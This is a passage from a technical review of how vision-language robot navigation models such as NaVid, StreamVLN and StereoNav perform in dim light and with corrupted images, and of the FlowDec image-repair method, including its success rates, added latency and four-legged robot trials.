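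| NaVid | "Lightout", more detailed routes (RxR) | 45.7 | 39.4 | 14 |

NaVid had the largest loss, in a test that dimmed a rendered ceiling lamp to about 1/17 of its light. The amount of light doesn't explain this, because StreamVLN and JanusVLN received nominally darker images and lost far less. Their images had pixel values cut to a fifth, which corresponds to about 1/34 of the light by DarkQA's conversion.

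Dimming every lamp in a rendered scene by the same factor has the same effect as scaling down the image's brightness, apart from rounding and any exposure adjustment, so rendering doesn't automatically make dim light harder to interpret. Rendering matters more when the balance of light changes, as it did with the robot's lamp, which lit the wall ahead and left the sides darker. NaVid did about as badly with that lamp as under the dim ceiling light.

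The model and the setting probably matter more than how the dim light is rendered. StreamVLN and JanusVLN are newer than NaVid and succeed much more often in ordinary light. NaVid's performance fell about half as much under "lightout" as under the dimmed ceiling lamp, but the "lightout" test used a different simulator and didn't require a humanoid to stay upright. Running NaVid on the ceiling-light study's routes, with the bright images scaled to 6% of their light, would isolate the effect of rendering.

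Wang, Fang and colleagues also tested their own model, StereoNav, which estimates depth from two colour cameras. Scaling down the brightness lowered its success rate by 3.8 points, compared with 4.3 for StreamVLN and 4.0 for JanusVLN. Stereo depth gave no clear protection, perhaps because it is estimated from the same darkened images. StereoNav had a higher success rate in ordinary light (72.8%), but the comparison is not fair because it also receives the goal's location as a red dot in the picture.

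### Cleaning the image with FlowDec

FlowDec repairs each camera image before the navigation model receives it, so the model needs no retraining. Zhang and Chen trained a network to turn random noise into a clean image, using the damaged image as a guide. The process starts from a mixture of 95% noise and 5% damaged image to save time and keep the result close to the original.

A program that repairs each frame separately may draw the same wall differently in successive frames, which can confuse a robot that navigates by its recent images. FlowDec therefore checks whether the change between two repaired frames fits the robot's last action, since an action such as a left turn should shift the view in a typical way. If the change doesn't fit, FlowDec repairs the frame again using the previous one, and blends the two results if the second fits better.

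FlowDec raised NaVid's average success rate by a relative 25.33% on R2R, a standard set of routes, and by 9.37% on RxR, whose instructions are more detailed. Based on the published scores, success rose from about 21.6% to 27.0% on R2R and from 30.7% to 33.6% on RxR. FlowDec recovered roughly a quarter of the lost success on R2R and a fifth on RxR.

Zhang and Chen calculated FlowDec's gains from the six most harmful kinds of image damage: snow, fog, image compression, reduced contrast and two types of noise. They left out "lightout" and excess brightness because NaVid performed better under those, so the gains don't show that FlowDec helps in the dark. Reduced contrast is the closest of the six to darkness, but it cut NaVid's success rate on R2R to 20.6%, compared with 29.8% under "lightout".

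FlowDec's repair adds 173 milliseconds to the 370 that NaVid needs per step, making each step 47% longer and adding about 12 seconds to a typical 70-step episode. Two competing repair programs took 588 and 1,411 milliseconds. On clean images, FlowDec lowered success only slightly, from 41.40% to 40.89% on R2R and from 45.65% to 45.41% on RxR. It could therefore run on every image, without first detecting which ones are bad.

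Small robots may have little computing power to spare for repairs, and reducing computation elsewhere can make navigation more fragile. Kang, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN*, more than halved the computation of several navigation models, partly by skipping camera views that seemed unimportant. Under natural image damage such as changed lighting, the faster version lost 7% to 10% more performance than the original.

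Zhang and Chen also tested FlowDec on a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each of four tasks. In the two outdoor tasks, which involved changing light and motion blur, the robot succeeded in 2 and 7 trials without FlowDec, and in 6 and 8 with it. The difference between the totals, 9 of 40 and 14 of 40, is small enough that it could be due to chance. The blur also makes it impossible to tell how much of any gain came from coping with the light.
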